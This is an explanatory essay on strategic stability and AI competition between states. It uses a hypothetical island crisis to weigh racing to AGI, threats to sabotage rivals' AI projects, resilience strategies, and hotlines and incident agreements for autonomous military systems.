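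A state that keeps a weapon secret can also cause the crisis that the weapon would help it win, because a challenger that knew its boats were vulnerable might not have sent them.

Governments sometimes compromise by admitting they have a capability without explaining how it works. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. Such admissions build a general reputation, but another state can't tell from them which of its own systems are at risk and may respond by checking everything.

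### Acting before it is too late

A state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early. Suppose the defender values the island at 10 and would suffer losses of 2 in any war over it. It has a 50% chance of winning this year, but expects only a 20% chance next year, after the challenger's new boats arrive. Fighting is therefore worth 3 on average this year and nothing next year. The defender should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the challenger will leave the island alone.

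Nuclear weapons normally remove this temptation. In the example, a 0.3% chance of the war turning nuclear would be enough to cancel the gain from fighting now. A nuclear first strike is unattractive for the same reason. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be to justify one. If the attacker loses nothing in the strike itself, the prize must exceed (1 − π)*D*/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate and *D* is the damage from retaliation. For an island worth 10 and damage of 1,000, the attacker would need to be just over 99% sure of success.

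*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. In its model, the first state to build an AGI it can control dominates the others completely, so they can't threaten to retaliate. If the first state to build an AGI can't control it, the others suffer the resulting disaster too. Holding back is therefore unsafe, whereas it would be safe for a state with a second-strike capability.

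Whether states should race under these conditions depends on how good winning would be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the usual argument for racing, in which each state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. The paper argues that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and that the winner might not gain control over everyone else. It therefore lowers the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

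Even with those payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. If racing alone were worth only 2, a state should hold back as long as it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the better argument that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because a state that races may persuade its rival that it has to race as well.

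### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to prevent such a race by making any attempt to win it likely to fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

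Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI deterrence would work because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, the chips come through fragile supply chains, and security at most labs is lax. Their main red line is AI research that runs without people, because this might let one state leap far ahead or lose control of what it had built. They accept that other red lines may have to stay vague at first, and want governments to clarify them through regular talks.

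Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one respect. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would stop the project before it could be used. Threatening sabotage is therefore closer to a threat of denial, and if the saboteur simply destroys the project, that is brute force.

That difference is behind Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Its owner should carry on unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is at least 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it would force that state to spend money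 on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous research. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of deterring the race.

David Abecassis argues that AI research without people might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even if progress is slow, it may be hard to tell when a lab has crossed the line, because it could replace its researchers a few at a time. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other. If they are right, there is less reason to race or to risk a war by stopping a rival.

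The proposal faces all three problems that affect other new weapons. A saboteur with secret access to a rival's data centre can't prove it has that access without helping the rival remove it. It could commit a small act of sabotage as a warning, but each warning would use up some of the access. A missile aimed at the data centre can stay in plain view, but a threat to attack a nuclear power's territory with missiles is hard to believe.

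Defensive measures can look offensive here too. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But labs also need protection from criminals and terrorists, and rivals can't tell from tighter security whom it is meant to keep out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve anyway, partly because AI will find and fix software flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states could stop a rival's project only with missiles. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

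The incentive to act early may be the hardest to remove. A state that sees its chance of successful sabotage shrinking each month has a reason to strike before the red line is reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an AI race would create this pressure with or without their proposal, and that escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Their critics don't dispute that a race without rules would be dangerous, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater nuclear risk. They also think sabotage could only slow progress. The delay might be valuable, but better algorithms and chips would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary.

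In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest nearly the opposite approach, which is to deter conflict by making AI projects and the systems around them more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when the rivalry steadied as each superpower came to believe that enough of its forces would survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. A state can't fully follow both strategies, because MAIM needs projects to stay vulnerable. Resilience seems safer if a state could survive its rival's head start, but it would help little if the first superintelligence really did settle the rivalry.

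### Could AI make deterrence steadier?

Trinkunas and Lin sketch the case for optimism as devil's advocates, since most scholars in their roundtable aren't optimistic. Horowitz takes the case more seriously.

His strongest argument is that second-strike forces are hard to track and destroy. Even after finding mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to follow every one at once across a large country, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. Small underwater drones struggle to follow submarines because they have limited power and poor communications.

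The odds favour the side that is hiding its launchers. A challenger with a 99% chance of destroying each of the defender's fifty launchers has only about a 61% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, as the island example required, it would need a 99.98% chance against each one. These figures assume that the launchers survive or fail independently, so they would not apply to a single cyberattack that disabled all fifty, which would give the defender much more reason to worry.

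AI could also improve the defender's odds by helping it deceive an attacker's sensors. Trinkunas and Lin would add many small satellites as backups and more sensors to detect hypersonic missiles. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines might stay out for months, which could reassure a country with few nuclear weapons. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think, but the gain disappears if the other side keeps improving too. If new missiles arrive four minutes sooner and new software detects them four minutes sooner, leaders have the same amount of time as before.

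Trinkunas and Lin see another reason for hope in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has used drones and missiles to cripple Russia's Black Sea fleet and attack its oil industry. Other aggressors may take this as a warning. But these capabilities did not deter Russia from invading, partly because Ukraine built many of them after the war began.

Horowitz argues that the optimists and pessimists may each be right at different times. When a technology is new, people often trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With more experience, their trust comes to match how well it works. The first stage is the most dangerous. In 2003, for example, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their operators relied on faulty identification. Horowitz also cites an experiment in which people using a very reliable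 but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

This account works well for equipment that soldiers use every day. It is less reassuring about software that warns of nuclear attack, because operators can learn from its false alarms but not from how it handles a real attack. They might reach the last stage for routine tasks but never for detecting a real attack, which matters most.

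Horowitz also expects states with less confidence in their second-strike forces to take more risks with AI. A state that trusts those forces has little need to automate them, but North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. A powerful state that used AI to hunt such a rival's launchers could therefore push it toward a dangerous automated launch system.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce the danger without limiting weapons. Horowitz lists four common kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, agreeing on rules for military encounters, and limiting readiness or operations. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control over AI, partly because inspectors have nothing suitable to measure. Under an earlier nuclear treaty, inspectors could use neutron readings to tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted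 SS-25 that looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously in a crisis.

Hotlines are the oldest and simplest measure. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Indian and Pakistani officers arranged their ceasefire of May 2025 by telephone. In the island crisis, a hotline would help if one of the challenger's boats fired by mistake and the challenger could explain what had happened before the defender responded. It would be too slow to stop a forty-second battle between machines, but a call afterwards might prevent another.

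Even when two states have a hotline, one may not answer it. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2025, the American defence secretary said that he and a new Chinese minister had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems.

The usual model for managing encounters between uncrewed systems is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Horowitz credits its notification procedures and information sharing with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. He proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" that would encourage states to tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and about accidents involving them. It was still only a proposal in spring 2026. The commitments governments have already made, including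 the pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, aren't binding.

An agreement like Horowitz's could require the challenger's boats to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and obey a recall signal. The defender could easily check the distance, but not how much autonomy the boats had. If one fired, the challenger would struggle to prove that the software had failed.

States have ordinary reasons to refuse such agreements. Sharing information about an AI system might reveal its weaknesses or help a rival build a better one. Horowitz expects these risks to make the United States cautious with China. He would start with technology that improves safety without improving performance, such as the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but says nobody knows how to do this for AI. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may also want to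 keep the option of automatic launch.

A challenger that uses the risk of war to pressure a defender has another reason to reject a minimum distance between their forces. Suppose the rule would cut the daily risk of war from 0.1% to 0.01%. The total risk would then take about a hundred days, instead of ten, to reach the defender's limit of 1%. By Nalebuff's reasoning, the longer standoff wouldn't change who won. But three months at sea would cost the challenger more and give the defender time to find allies or another way to supply its garrison. The challenger might still accept a hotline, because it needs to hear that the defender has given in.

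Defenders can also gain from danger, and in Schram's extended model, a defender that can choose the level of nuclear instability sometimes increases it. In the table for the island, deterrence requires an 80% chance of winning a conventional war when the risk is 0.12%, but only a 67% chance when the risk is 0.25%. A defender that could afford only the smaller force needed for a 67% chance would have a reason to reject rules that made war safer. Western governments similarly relied on nuclear risk to protect West Berlin, which they could hardly have held by conventional means.

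A reasonable objection to making encounters safer is that they may then become more common. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared rules for safer encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. China would prefer American ships and aircraft to stay further away, and some danger may help keep them there.

States will probably find these measures easiest to accept in peacetime, before they know which of them will want to use the risk of escalation. Horowitz expects an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems to work best then. But a government can withdraw from such measures when a crisis starts. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States, including talks on safety at sea.
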